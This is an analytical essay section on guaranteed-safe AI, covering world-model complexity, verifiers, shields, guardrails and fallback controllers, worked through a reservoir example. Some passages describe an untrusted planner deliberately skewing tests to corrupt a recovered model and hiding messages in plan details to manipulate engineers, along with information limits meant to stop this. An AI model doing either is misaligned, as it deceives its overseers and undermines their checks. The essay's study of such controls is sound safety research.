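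A row of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because no program does much better than copying them out. The second million digits of pi look random, but a small program can produce them by calculating pi and throwing away the first million digits. That calculation takes a long time, so these digits may be deep. Perfect chess also seems to come from a small program that runs for a long time. Bennett adds that the depth of pi's digits is unproven, and nobody has ruled out a short, fast program for perfect play on an ordinary chessboard.

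Bennett's distinction fits plans well, although he was writing about how organised things such as living creatures come about. An engineer might learn twenty mechanisms one at a time, but there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, ways to put them into a ten-step sequence. Finding the best sequence may take an enormous search, and the only explanation for why it is best may be that all the others did worse. An engineer who understands the model completely could therefore still be unable to follow the plan.

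However, not every subject has short rules. Bennett uses the term "frozen accidents" for details of a genome that could just as well have turned out differently. He estimates that two cells from opposite ends of a higher organism share at least roughly a hundred million bits of information, because they carry the same genome with the same accidents. Printed at eight bits per character, this would fill about 5,000 pages. No theory can shorten it much, because accidents don't follow from anything simpler. A safety model for a medicine wouldn't need all of that information, but it would probably need much more than a page.

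### Whether a good controller must contain a model

Critics can also argue from the planner's abilities. If anything that acts well in the world must contain a model of it, then a planner that acts superhumanly well must contain a superhuman model, and a simpler model may not be enough to check its plans.

The best-known theorem of this kind is more than fifty years old. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system that can be in various states with known probabilities, and a regulator that responds to it. The state and the response together determine an outcome z. A regulator is good, by their definition, if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measured the variation by the entropy,

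H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. This regulator could make outcomes less varied by always giving, in that state, the response that leads to whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't the best possible regulator. In the best regulator, then, all the responses used in a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule that gives a single response for each state.

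In the theorem, "model" means only that rule. For example, the reservoir's backup plan opens the gate wide at every level, so the reservoir is always empty just before the rain. If the outcome is the level at that moment, it never varies, so the plan is a perfect regulator. The plan gives one response for each level, so it is a model of the reservoir under the theorem's definition. But nobody could learn anything about rain from it, or even tell from its response how full the reservoir was. Conant and Ashby knew that adjusting the definition of a model could make almost any such claim true, though they thought theirs was substantial enough to state.

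Wentworth (2021) makes the same criticism in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* and adds that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly. There is also practical evidence against the claim in the theorem's title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that do their job apparently without a model.

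Wentworth repaired the theorem by changing the task. The regulator first receives some data about the system and may keep only a summary. Later it receives more data, which also determine its goal, and then it acts. The summary must be as small as possible without ever leading to a worse decision. If the later tasks are so varied that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them, the summary has to contain exactly the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would give to each state of the system after seeing the early data.

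The online essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* illustrates this with a network that learns to drive. The network can discard training data about aeroplanes overhead, because they never affect how it should drive, but it has to keep what it has learned about heavy clouds, because they can bring rain, which does affect how it should drive.

A planner that has to handle many different goals probably needs a world model, but a plan for a single goal may not need one, as the example of the wide-open gate shows. Wentworth's proof also does not specify how the regulator encodes its probabilities, so even a perfect model could be in a form nobody can read.

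### Recovering a model from a planner's behaviour

The Google DeepMind paper *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that anyone who watches what a sufficiently capable agent does when given different goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves.

The environment in their proof has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with some probability P, which never changes. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every such goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.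 Such an agent is a planner, because it produces a different policy for each goal.

Suppose an agent like this runs the reservoir, and the town can drain the reservoir after an overflow. An outsider wants to know how often exactly one unit of rain falls in an hour, but can only give the agent goals and watch its actions. When the reservoir is empty and the gate is closed, one unit of rain raises the level to 1. So the outsider sets an either-or goal. Under both options, the agent must return to level 0 and close the gate 100 times. The first option succeeds if the level then goes to 1 after at most r of those closings, and the second succeeds if it does so after more than r. The agent has to choose one option and pursue it, and the goal is designed so that its actions reveal the choice.

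The agent can't change the rain, so it can only choose the likelier side. If the true probability is 0.3, the median number of successes is 30, so a perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 50. It switches when r reaches the median, so the outsider can estimate the probability from where it switches. Doing this for every state, action and next state gives the whole model.

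An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, this comes to about 0.07 for goals of 100 steps and about 0.007 for goals of 10,000 steps. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned accurate probabilities, even if it fails quite often.

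They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's competence assumption. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and shows that the result also holds for less general agents.

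A world model and a sufficiently general planner are roughly equally complex if complexity is measured by the length of the shortest description. A short program can turn a model into a planner by searching through all the plans, and another short program can turn the planner back into a model by querying it. So the critics are right that a model which captures all of a general planner's information about its environment can't have a much shorter description than the planner.

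The theorem is less informative about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, then with goals of 100 steps and a failure rate of 0.1, the error may be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself. A very capable agent could still fail to distinguish an event that happens once in a thousand tries from one that happens five times as often. Safety checks often depend on such events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect only at achieving immediate results may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

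### A recovered model need not be readable

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract the world model from an agent and use it to check what the agent proposes, which could help with safety in areas where AI systems know more than human scientists. That might give the verifier an accurate model, but people wouldn't necessarily understand it.

The method produces a list of probabilities, one for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the list has 2,000 entries. A machine with 30 parts, each of which either works or doesn't, has about a billion states, so the list for a single action would have about 10^18 entries. Engineers can understand such a machine because they know which parts affect which others, but the list doesn't supply that knowledge. Richens and colleagues give a case in which the probabilities are compatible both with X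 influencing Y and with Y influencing X.

The states may be no more readable than the probabilities. If the planner works from camera images, a state might be a million pixel values, and somebody would still have to find out which patterns correspond to a crack in the dam. The proof also assumes that the agent is competent. If an untrusted planner chose badly on the test goals, by accident or on purpose, the error bound wouldn't apply and the model could be wrong.

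*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is more hopeful, arguing that the world model should be easier to read than the rest of a network because many parts of the network have to draw on the same knowledge, which requires a consistent format. It also expects different learners to arrive at similar concepts, since some ways of dividing up the world are more efficient. But the essay acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. That looks more like separate associations than one orderly model. The essay attributes this partly to poor tools for looking inside networks and partly to networks that weren't yet capable enough.

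### The argument from dangerous capability

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world may be too chaotic for anyone to model accurately enough. They point out that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which it could hardly do without predicting the results of its actions. They argue that if an AI can be powerful enough to endanger humanity, it must also be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

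The theorem from Richens and colleagues supports this up to a point. They prove that an agent that succeeds reliably at many long tasks must have learned how its environment works. This seems a fairly good reply to the claim that accurate models are impossible for anyone, but it shows only that a machine can have one. People might understand that model no better than they understand the plans. Dalrymple and colleagues concede something similar in the same part of their paper. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

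An AI could do great harm with accurate knowledge of a single route to disaster, whereas a verifier's model has to cover every route that a plan might take. Harm also doesn't always require reliable planning. An AI with a poor model and control of a power grid could do a great deal of damage by mistake, so its power to do damage wouldn't be evidence that a good model exists.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that the objection would count against any safety strategy, because every strategy rests on assumptions about the world. That is true, but some strategies need many more assumptions than others. A reviewer who approves only plans she understands has to predict the effects of just those plans, while a verifier that accepts plans from a superhuman planner needs a world model that can predict the effects of any plan it might receive.

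### Throwing away what people can't understand

In the discussion under his 2022 post on the open agency architecture, Dalrymple addressed a version of the objection that a useful neural network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it. He had similar intuitions about attempts to make a network safe by looking inside it, but he thought there were two ways to avoid the problem.

One option is to have the verifier check the plan, since a proof covers the whole network and not just the parts people understand.

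An AI may learn far more about the world than people can understand, but Dalrymple would let this knowledge have large effects on the world only after people understand it. They would discard the parts of the AI's world model that they can't understand and keep a smaller model that they understand fully. He thought this was probably feasible for world models but not for policies, because even in a simple world like Go, the best policies can be much better than anything people understand.

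The capability lost depends on how useful the discarded parts were. Suppose a network has learned to predict from upstream sensors, an hour ahead and without error, whether two units of rain will fall on the reservoir, and nobody can explain how. With these predictions, the gate could safely stay closed at level 1 in nine hours out of ten. If the engineers discard them, they might cautiously assume that up to two units may fall in any hour. Then the only plan that guarantees the reservoir never overflows is to empty it every hour. The check is still safe, but the town loses water it could have kept.

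The engineers could still make some use of the forecast. They could compare it with the actual rainfall for a few years and put its error rate into the model, as they would with any other instrument. A number that everybody understands would then replace a mechanism that nobody understands. This works as long as the forecast stays as accurate as it was in the test. It could fail if the climate changes, or if the plan itself alters the conditions that the sensors measure.

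Dalrymple didn't expect the discarded parts to matter much for the purpose he had in mind. In the same discussion, he said the world model would mostly bring together science that people already understand. He expected the need for ingenuity at much faster than human speed to be in engineering, which is the planner's job.

### When the objection holds

The complexity objection holds against a design when good plans are safe only because of facts that people can't put into a model they understand. There may be too many of these facts, as with the accidents of biology. They may exist only as patterns inside a neural network, or nobody may have discovered them yet. Even then, the objection fails if engineers can replace the missing facts with something simpler, such as a cautious assumption or a measured error rate, and good plans still pass.

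It also holds when a plan can do harm through mechanisms that nobody has listed and that the limits on its actions don't rule out. The verifier may then accept a dangerous plan. The designers can add the missing mechanisms, which makes the world model larger, or restrict the planner further, which excludes some good plans.

The objection is weakest where the plan can act only through a few well-understood mechanisms that can be combined in a huge number of ways. Scheduling pumps in a city's water network may come close to this. The check adds less when plans follow from the model in a few easy steps, because a reviewer who understood the model could then understand the plans too.

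## Safe plans rejected because the model is imprecise

The main reply to the complexity objection is that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow many possible outcomes, as long as it never rules out one that can really happen. An engineer who can't predict a pump's exact temperature may still know that it stays below 50 degrees. If the pump is safe at every temperature below 50, the engineer doesn't need a more precise prediction.

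A model like this is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. A plan that is safe in every case the model allows is therefore safe in reality. But the verifier may also make a *false rejection*, refusing a safe plan because it fails in a case that the model allows but that can't really happen.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI answer many of their critics by arguing that a world model has to be true but doesn't have to be complete. This weakens the complexity objection, because a sound model can be very short. The shortest, "anything can happen", is irrefutable but useless, because it would reject every plan that could conceivably do harm. A design that relies on sound overapproximation therefore avoids the capability cost only if good plans still pass under a model simple enough for people to build and understand.

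### Ways of leaving things open

A nondeterministic model allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities, as the chess tables do with Black's replies. A model can also give a *set of probability distributions*. The reservoir's engineers might know, for instance, only that the probability of two units of rain in an hour is between 0 and 0.3. The verifier then finds the distribution in that range that is worst for the plan, and accepts the plan only if it meets the specification under that distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to express this kind of uncertainty as well as ordinary probabilities, and they suggest nondeterminism for modelling people.

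In a footnote, they state what it takes for a simplified model to be sound. Let X be the set of detailed states that the real system can be in, and A the set of states in the model. Let f describe how the real state changes in one step and g how the model's state changes, and let a match each real state with the model states that describe it. The condition is

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right and ⪯ means roughly "allows no more than". In words: let the real system take a step, and then describe the result in the model's terms. The model, starting from a description of the old state, must have allowed that result. If this holds for every single step, it also holds for any number of steps in a row.

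Rounding can make a simple model break the condition. Suppose the reservoir really holds 1.9 units, which the model rounds down to level 1. The gate releases one unit, 1.2 units of rain fall, and the reservoir ends the hour with 2.1 units, which is level 2. If the model also rounds the rain down to one unit, it predicts level 1, so it isn't sound. The engineers could measure in tenths of a unit, which shrinks the error but gives the model ten times as many levels. Or they could keep whole units and have the model allow for the level ending up one higher than the sum. In that vaguer model, two units of rain might overflow even a reservoir at level 0, so every plan has a risk of at least 10% in the first hour and fails the 2% limit.

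Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a more abstract model can make checking easier but may make less accurate predictions. As a model becomes simpler, its predictions have to become vaguer for it to stay sound, and this vagueness causes the check to reject some safe plans.

### The reservoir with uncertain rainfall

Plan B, which releases one unit at levels 1 and 2, has a true risk of 1%, the chance that two units of rain fall in both hours. Suppose the engineers know only that the probability of two units in an hour is at most 0.3. The worst-case risk is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the verifier rejects the plan even though its true risk is still 1%.

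Plan C, the engineers' backup of opening the gate wide at every level, still passes. It releases an average of 1.5 units over the two hours, compared with 1.4 for Plan B, so the false rejection costs the town a tenth of a unit. The loss becomes total if the engineers can't exclude an hour with three units of rain:

| What the engineers know about an hour's rain | Worst case, Plan B | Worst case, Plan C | Plans that pass |
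|---|---|---|---|
| Two units with probability exactly 10% | 1% | 0% | B and C |
| Two units with probability up to 30% | 9% | 0% | C |
| Anything from zero to two units, no probabilities | 100% | 0% | C |
| Two units up to 30%, three units up to 5% | 19% | 10% | None |

In the last row, no gate setting can help, so the verifier rejects every plan, including plans that would be safe if three units never actually fall.

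Plan B can pass if the engineers collect enough data to put the probability of two units below about 14%, since 0.14 × 0.14 is just under 2%. Suppose two units fall in 10 of 100 recorded hours. A standard 95% confidence interval then reaches up to 17.6%, so the worst case is 3.1% and the plan still fails. If two units fall in 30 of 300 hours, the interval reaches only 14.0%, the worst case is 1.95%, and the plan passes. No record can bring the upper limit for three-unit rain to zero, but about 370 hours without such a downpour bring it down to 1%, which is low enough for Plan C.

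### A test for dangerous viruses

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI argue that a verifier could check whether a DNA sequence is dangerous without predicting what a virus does to a person. Some critics say no reliable check is possible, because that prediction would require simulating a whole body molecule by molecule. Supporters reply that a virus has to get into human cells to infect someone, so the verifier could pair each protein that the virus's genes code for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could interact in a way that lets the virus in. Each model would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. The virus can't infect people if no pair lets it in, whatever happens in the rest of the body.

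The supporters accept that this test would also exclude some helpful gene therapies, since a therapy may need to enter cells too, and would flag many useful drugs. They hope to allow some of these treatments by finding an antibody against each protein that might let something enter a cell, and forbidding only the sequences for which no antibody exists. They concede that this is not yet possible.

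The test illustrates how much a cautious model can leave out, but it can guarantee only that a virus isn't infectious, not that a sequence is harmless. A sequence might code for a toxin, which can hurt people without any virus entering a cell.

Other critics find it ridiculous to claim that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful for problems like this, and they want to see a demonstration. They complain that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but much more open ones to show that the world needs it. They also think that anyone who believed in the guarantee would see no point in monitoring the system at run time. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on a model and the monitor tests that model. But the advice to install a monitor does suggest that supporters aren't sure their models would be sound.

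Engineers have built useful overapproximations. The ACAS X model used conservative assumptions about how hard the pilot accelerates, and most of the advisory table still passed. But its assumption that the intruder would fly straight was not conservative.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Engineers who aren't certain that their model is sound can try to quantify their doubt with the (1 − ε)^n bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε is the highest probability of a model error at any one of the n steps.

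The assurance falls as the number of steps, n, grows. With an error probability of 0.001 per step, it is 99% after ten steps but 37% after 1,000. With an error probability of one in a million per step, it is 99.9% after 1,000 steps. To keep the assurance at 99% over n steps, the engineers need an error probability of about 0.01/n per step.

Engineers can often lower ε by making the model vaguer, but then more safe plans are rejected. Suppose three units of rain fall about once in 1,000 hours. If the engineers leave this out of the model, they lose only 0.2 percentage points of assurance over two hours, but over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, assurance drops to 37%. If they include it and can say only that its probability is at most 5%, no plan passes even for two hours.

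The bound is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a disaster, when many would be harmless. But it can also be far too optimistic. The limit on ε has to hold while the plan is running, and a planner that searches hard for good results may steer towards situations in which the model is wrong. An error rate measured while people ran the reservoir wouldn't show whether the limit holds when the planner runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula as a very simple example, and it doesn't provide a way to find ε.

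### Shields

Some of the most direct measurements of how much imprecision reduces capability come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A *shield* is a verifier that checks one action at a time. It blocks actions that could lead to a violation of the safety specification, and the learning program, however opaque, chooses among the rest.

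In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from the specification and a conservative model of the program's surroundings. They treat safety as a game between the program and its surroundings. The shield permits an action only if the program can still stay safe afterwards, whichever of the moves allowed by the model the surroundings make.

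One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, between one and two litres flow in each second, and between zero and one litre flows out. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. In the worst case this adds six litres, so the shield won't let the program open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the engineers knew that the inflow was always one litre per second, the program could open the valve at up to 96 litres.

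Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if it would be dangerous in some environment that fits the model. All the false rejections therefore come from the model, and a better shield couldn't remove them. In their experiments, shielded programs did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. The grid-world experiments used precise models, so they don't show how much a vague model reduces performance. The tank experiment is a better test because its model was vague. The programs still reached an optimal policy with the shield on, presumably because the best policy didn't need the last few litres.

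A strict shield can run into the same trouble as the verifier in the last row of the reservoir table. Where chance plays a part, there may be no action that excludes harm altogether. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. They allow an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

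where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, with δ = 0.5 the program may take up to twice the minimum risk, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At least one action always survives, so the system never comes to a halt. In exchange, the shield no longer guarantees any fixed level of safety, because it lets the least dangerous action through even when every action is dangerous. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues report better performance and fewer safety violations than without a shield. They estimated how the other moving characters behave by watching them, and then used the estimates as if they were exact.

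In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace such estimates with ranges. They try each action in each state many times in a simulator and calculate, for each possible next state, a range that very probably contains the true probability. Their shield tracks a *violation budget*, the remaining probability with which the program is allowed to violate the specification. It allows an action only if the average of the budgets for the possible next states, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, is no larger than the current budget.

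On the small reservoir, the budget starts at 2%. If two units of rain fall in the first hour with a probability of exactly 0.1, the shield can set aside a budget of 20% for that case, since 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Releasing one unit at level 2 then carries a 10% risk in the second hour, which is within the budget. If the probability may be as high as 0.3, the budget for that case is only 6.7%, and the same action carries a risk of up to 30%. The shield then allows it only as an occasional random choice, and otherwise the program has to open the gate wide. The shield has in effect turned Plan B into Plan C rather than rejecting it outright.

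Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that their shield can let through every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the ranges. So here too, how much the program loses depends on how wide the ranges are. They tested this on three small simulated tasks, each in two versions, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that they couldn't build a shield. With somewhat more, the programs were much safer than required and earned less reward. With many samples, the programs earned nearly as much as they did with a shield built from the true probabilities. Programs with shields built from a single estimate of each probability often earned good rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required level of safety. They ran each setting three times, and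 each safety figure comes from only 15 trial episodes.

This is good evidence that false rejections become rarer as data accumulate. But the data came from a simulator, where a program can try a dangerous action 20,000 times without hurting anyone. A town can't repeatedly overflow its reservoir to learn how likely an overflow is.

Worst-case assumptions can sometimes help a program learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world in which an opponent tries to catch the program. With a shield based on worst-case assumptions about the opponent, the program doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture, so its task is easier to learn. But the shield still blocks any good plans that those assumptions rule out.

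### A guardrail that considers many theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested a check that considers many theories of the world and weighs each by how well it fits the data. Nobody knows which theory is right, and the weighted average of their risk estimates may be too low if the right theory has little weight. The highest estimate among the plausible theories is a safe upper limit on the risk, as long as the right theory is one of them.

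The experiment is a gambling game with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but ends early if a payout exceeds a threshold, which makes the machine explode. The guardrail blocks a lever if any theory in the plausible set gives it a risk of explosion above a chosen limit. A theory is in the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

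When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward, even when the limit on risk was high. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few levers and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values worked about as well as averaging the theories' risk estimates.

The proof behind the guardrail applies only at cautious settings, where α is very small. To guarantee with 95% probability that the true theory always stays in the plausible set, α has to be less than 0.05 times that theory's starting probability. With 1,024 equally likely patterns, that limit is about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. The program could earn a reasonable reward only at settings without a guarantee.

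The game probably exaggerates the loss for many real tasks, because Bengio and colleagues deliberately made the most profitable levers the most dangerous. Still, they put overcaution first on their list of open problems. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. Rejections can also persist because nobody observes what a blocked action would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the system. This would help with actions that people already know how to take, but not with plans that only a superhuman planner can find.

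### Short horizons and a fallback controller

Engineers can also avoid false rejections by having the model predict over a shorter period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a plan for a limited time, after which it must pass the check again or the system goes into a safe mode. At the reservoir, each new check would start from the observed water level, so the model wouldn't have to allow for all the rain that might have fallen since the start of the season.

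The risks still add up. If a plan uses its full 2% allowance in every two-hour period, the chance of avoiding an overflow for 35 periods (just under three days) is below 50%. To hold the risk to 2% over a year, the engineers would need a limit of about five in a million per period. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about their game, where a 10% risk on every turn would mean a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 turns.

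A *fallback controller*, a simple plan that people understand and that can take over at any moment, greatly reduces what the model still has to cover. The verifier then only has to show that the opaque plan's next step or two will leave the system in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, rather than show that the opaque plan is safe for its whole duration. The engineers prove once that the fallback works from all those states.

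Suppose the town builds a larger reservoir that overflows at level 10, with the same gate and never more than two units of rain in an hour. The fallback is to open the gate wide. This always works from level 9 or below, because the gate releases two units, or all the water if there is less, before at most two more fall. The opaque plan may therefore use any gate setting that leaves the reservoir at level 9 or below even after two units of rain. At level 7 or lower, any setting is allowed. At level 8 the plan must release at least one unit, and at level 9 it must release two. The planner may rely on weather forecasts, electricity prices or patterns that nobody understands, but the only fact about the rain that the engineers have to include in their model is the limit of two units an hour.

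In the small reservoir, the same rule allows nothing better than Plan C. The fallback gives the planner freedom only where the system has spare capacity.

The verifier also rejects any plan that has to pass through a state from which the fallback can't recover. Even if the planner's opaque forecast correctly predicts that the next hour will be dry, the planner can't keep the gate closed at level 9. A surgeon can't undo a heart transplant halfway through, so a plan for the operation would need a model that covers everything until the patient is stable again. Other long-range plans can pass, even if their early steps look pointless. Under MONA, an overseer would have to see the use of those steps before approving them, whereas this verifier checks only whether the fallback could still take over.

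Short checks are weakest against harm that builds up slowly. Each movement of the gate might wear away a little of the riverbank. The fallback can lower the water level again, but it can't restore the bank, and a check that covers only the next hour won't detect the damage. To catch it, the engineers have to add erosion to the model and limit the total, which requires knowing how the river will behave over years.

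## Plans that work through people or through unknown science

It is much harder to put limits on a plan's effects when the plan works by changing what people do, or depends on biology that nobody has worked out. A river is also hard to predict over years, but engineers can survey its banks and estimate a maximum rate of erosion. A world model that covers human behavior or unknown biology tends to be either so detailed that people can't follow it or so vague that almost no plan passes the check.

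### Traffic lights and treaties

Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers may be unable to write accurate models by hand for systems as complex as the world economy, a sensitive ecosystem or the people who use an AI. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they give up accuracy to keep it readable. The model is nondeterministic, which means it allows each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance. The plan must meet the specification under all of them. One design can combine a precise model of its sensors with a vague model of the people around them.

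This works well for some plans. For example, a neural network might control every traffic light in a city, with a specification that cars from crossing roads must never be in a junction at the same time. The world model can allow any route and any crossing speed between 5 and 15 metres per second, as long as nobody enters on red, so it doesn't have to predict where anyone is going. If the junction is 30 metres across, the slowest car needs six seconds to clear it. Any plan that keeps all the lights red for six seconds at each change will therefore pass, however the network decides which road gets the next green.

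The vague model wastes time at the junction. A car at 10 metres per second clears the junction in three seconds, so half of each six-second pause is usually unnecessary. If the lights change twice a minute, that wastes a tenth of the junction's time. But the network can still use everything it has learned about commuters' habits to keep traffic moving, because the plan's safety doesn't depend on that knowledge.

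The limits on behaviour also have to be true, and some drivers run red lights. If the model lets any driver do so at any moment, no plan passes while there are cars on both roads. The engineers would have to measure how often it happens and accept a low probability of a collision instead of a guarantee against one. Even a good measurement can go out of date, because people adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which could invalidate a safety record from earlier test drives. Drivers in the city might learn that the lights stay red for six seconds in every direction, and start using the pause to get across.

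Suppose an AI advises a government on negotiating a treaty over a shared river. The two countries are close to war, so the specification is that the talks must not break down. If the model allows the other side to respond in any way, its delegates can walk out whatever the offer, so every strategy fails the specification. The verifier can still certify things that the government's own delegates control, for instance that they will never sign away more than a stated amount of water. That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the talks will succeed.

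A narrower model allows the verifier to approve some strategies. The government might assume that its neighbour will accept any share of the water larger than it could get without a treaty. Suppose experts can only estimate that no-treaty share at between 30% and 50%, and the true figure is 35%. The verifier then rejects every offer of 50% or less, although 36% would have been enough. The planner may be very good at judging the neighbour's position, but this doesn't help if the model doesn't include its judgement. The assumption could also be false, since a government may turn down an offer that would leave it better off if its voters would find the offer humiliating.

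The traffic plan has to cope with drivers, whereas the treaty plan works only if it changes the other side's mind. Modellers can use a set of possible behaviours to show that a plan survives whatever people do. To show that people will do what the plan needs, they have to rule out the other responses, which takes real knowledge of the people involved. The difficulty is with plans that become dangerous when persuasion fails. If failure would do no harm, the specification wouldn't have to mention it, and the government could simply try the strategy.

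### Crowds are easier than individuals

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI accept roughly this limit. They think the approach suits fields with well-established science, such as managing electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, but is less suitable where the outcome depends on particular individuals whose differences don't average out. They also don't recommend it for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

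If households act independently, the law of large numbers lets a model predict an electricity grid's total demand without predicting what each household will do. Suppose each of 100,000 households has a 5% chance of running a two-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. The number running will almost always be between 4,700 and 5,300, so the kettles will draw between 9.4 and 10.6 megawatts. A model that allowed every household to do anything would have to cover any demand from zero to 200 megawatts, and the grid would need far more spare capacity to pass the check.

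But households don't always act independently. Many people put the kettle on at half-time in a big football match. The plan can also cause households to act at the same time. If the planner cuts the price of electricity at 11 p.m., thousands of electric cars may start charging within the same minute, which a model based on ordinary evenings wouldn't predict. The engineers could study how customers respond to prices and add this to the model, or limit how sharply the plan may change the price. The limit is simpler, but it rules out any good plan that needs a sharper change.

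### Influence on the people who read the plan

A critic of guaranteed-safe AI has challenged its supporters to sketch a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it. The challenge is fair because supporters intend the approach for systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, partly since these systems might be able to model and exploit the human mind. It also applies to engineering plans, because a malicious planner could hide a message in irrelevant details of a pump design, where the engineers who build the pump would read it.

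One way to prevent manipulation is to limit how much information the AI can pass to people. If nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits, and each use of the AI passes on at most one bit, then people can use it fewer than N times without being manipulated. To limit each use to one bit, the verifier requires a proof that the plan is correct and that no other plan is. The AI can then choose only whether to submit that plan or decline to answer. If a looser version accepts any of k plans, the AI's choice among them can carry up to log₂ k bits.

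The small reservoir's timetable uses one of three gate settings for each of 24 hours, so there are 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, possible timetables. A free choice among them could carry a 38-bit message, enough for a few letters of text. If only 1,000 timetables pass the check, the choice can carry about 10 bits. The engineers could remove this choice by asking for the one timetable that wastes the least water according to their model, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. But then the planner could no longer use its private forecast of electricity prices to pick the most profitable of the acceptable timetables. The same freedom lets an opaque planner use knowledge missing from the model and send messages, so the engineers can't remove one ability without removing the other.

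The information limit is an attempt at a short, cautious model of the mind. Its main weakness is that nobody knows a safe value for N, which probably depends on whether the bits arrive within a minute or over a year. An AI might also pass on information through its response time or energy use. People's minds respond to their surroundings as well as to messages, so a plan that changes what they eat or breathe needs a separate check. Even if these problems could be solved, a limit of a few bits would exclude teaching, counselling and most advice.

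Supporters have also suggested penalising needlessly complicated designs, which would leave less room for hidden messages. A critic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, and that such penalties would probably remove helpful behaviour too. The critic argued that if a system can help in ways people hadn't considered, they can't be sure that it can't do harm. This seems right for a general adviser, but it is too strong for the reservoir, where a planner can affect the world only through the gate, even when it surprises the engineers with an excellent timetable.

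Changing the specification doesn't solve the problem for the chatbot either. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, which would avoid modeling all the effects of the advice. But the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult for opaque networks. People would also still disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

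The critic who asked about psychology also wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI systems only where formal checks are possible. The replies gave no figure. Supporters argue, plausibly, that the world economy could still grow enormously, since people could build many narrow systems, each with its own model and specification, without talking directly to a general-purpose AI.

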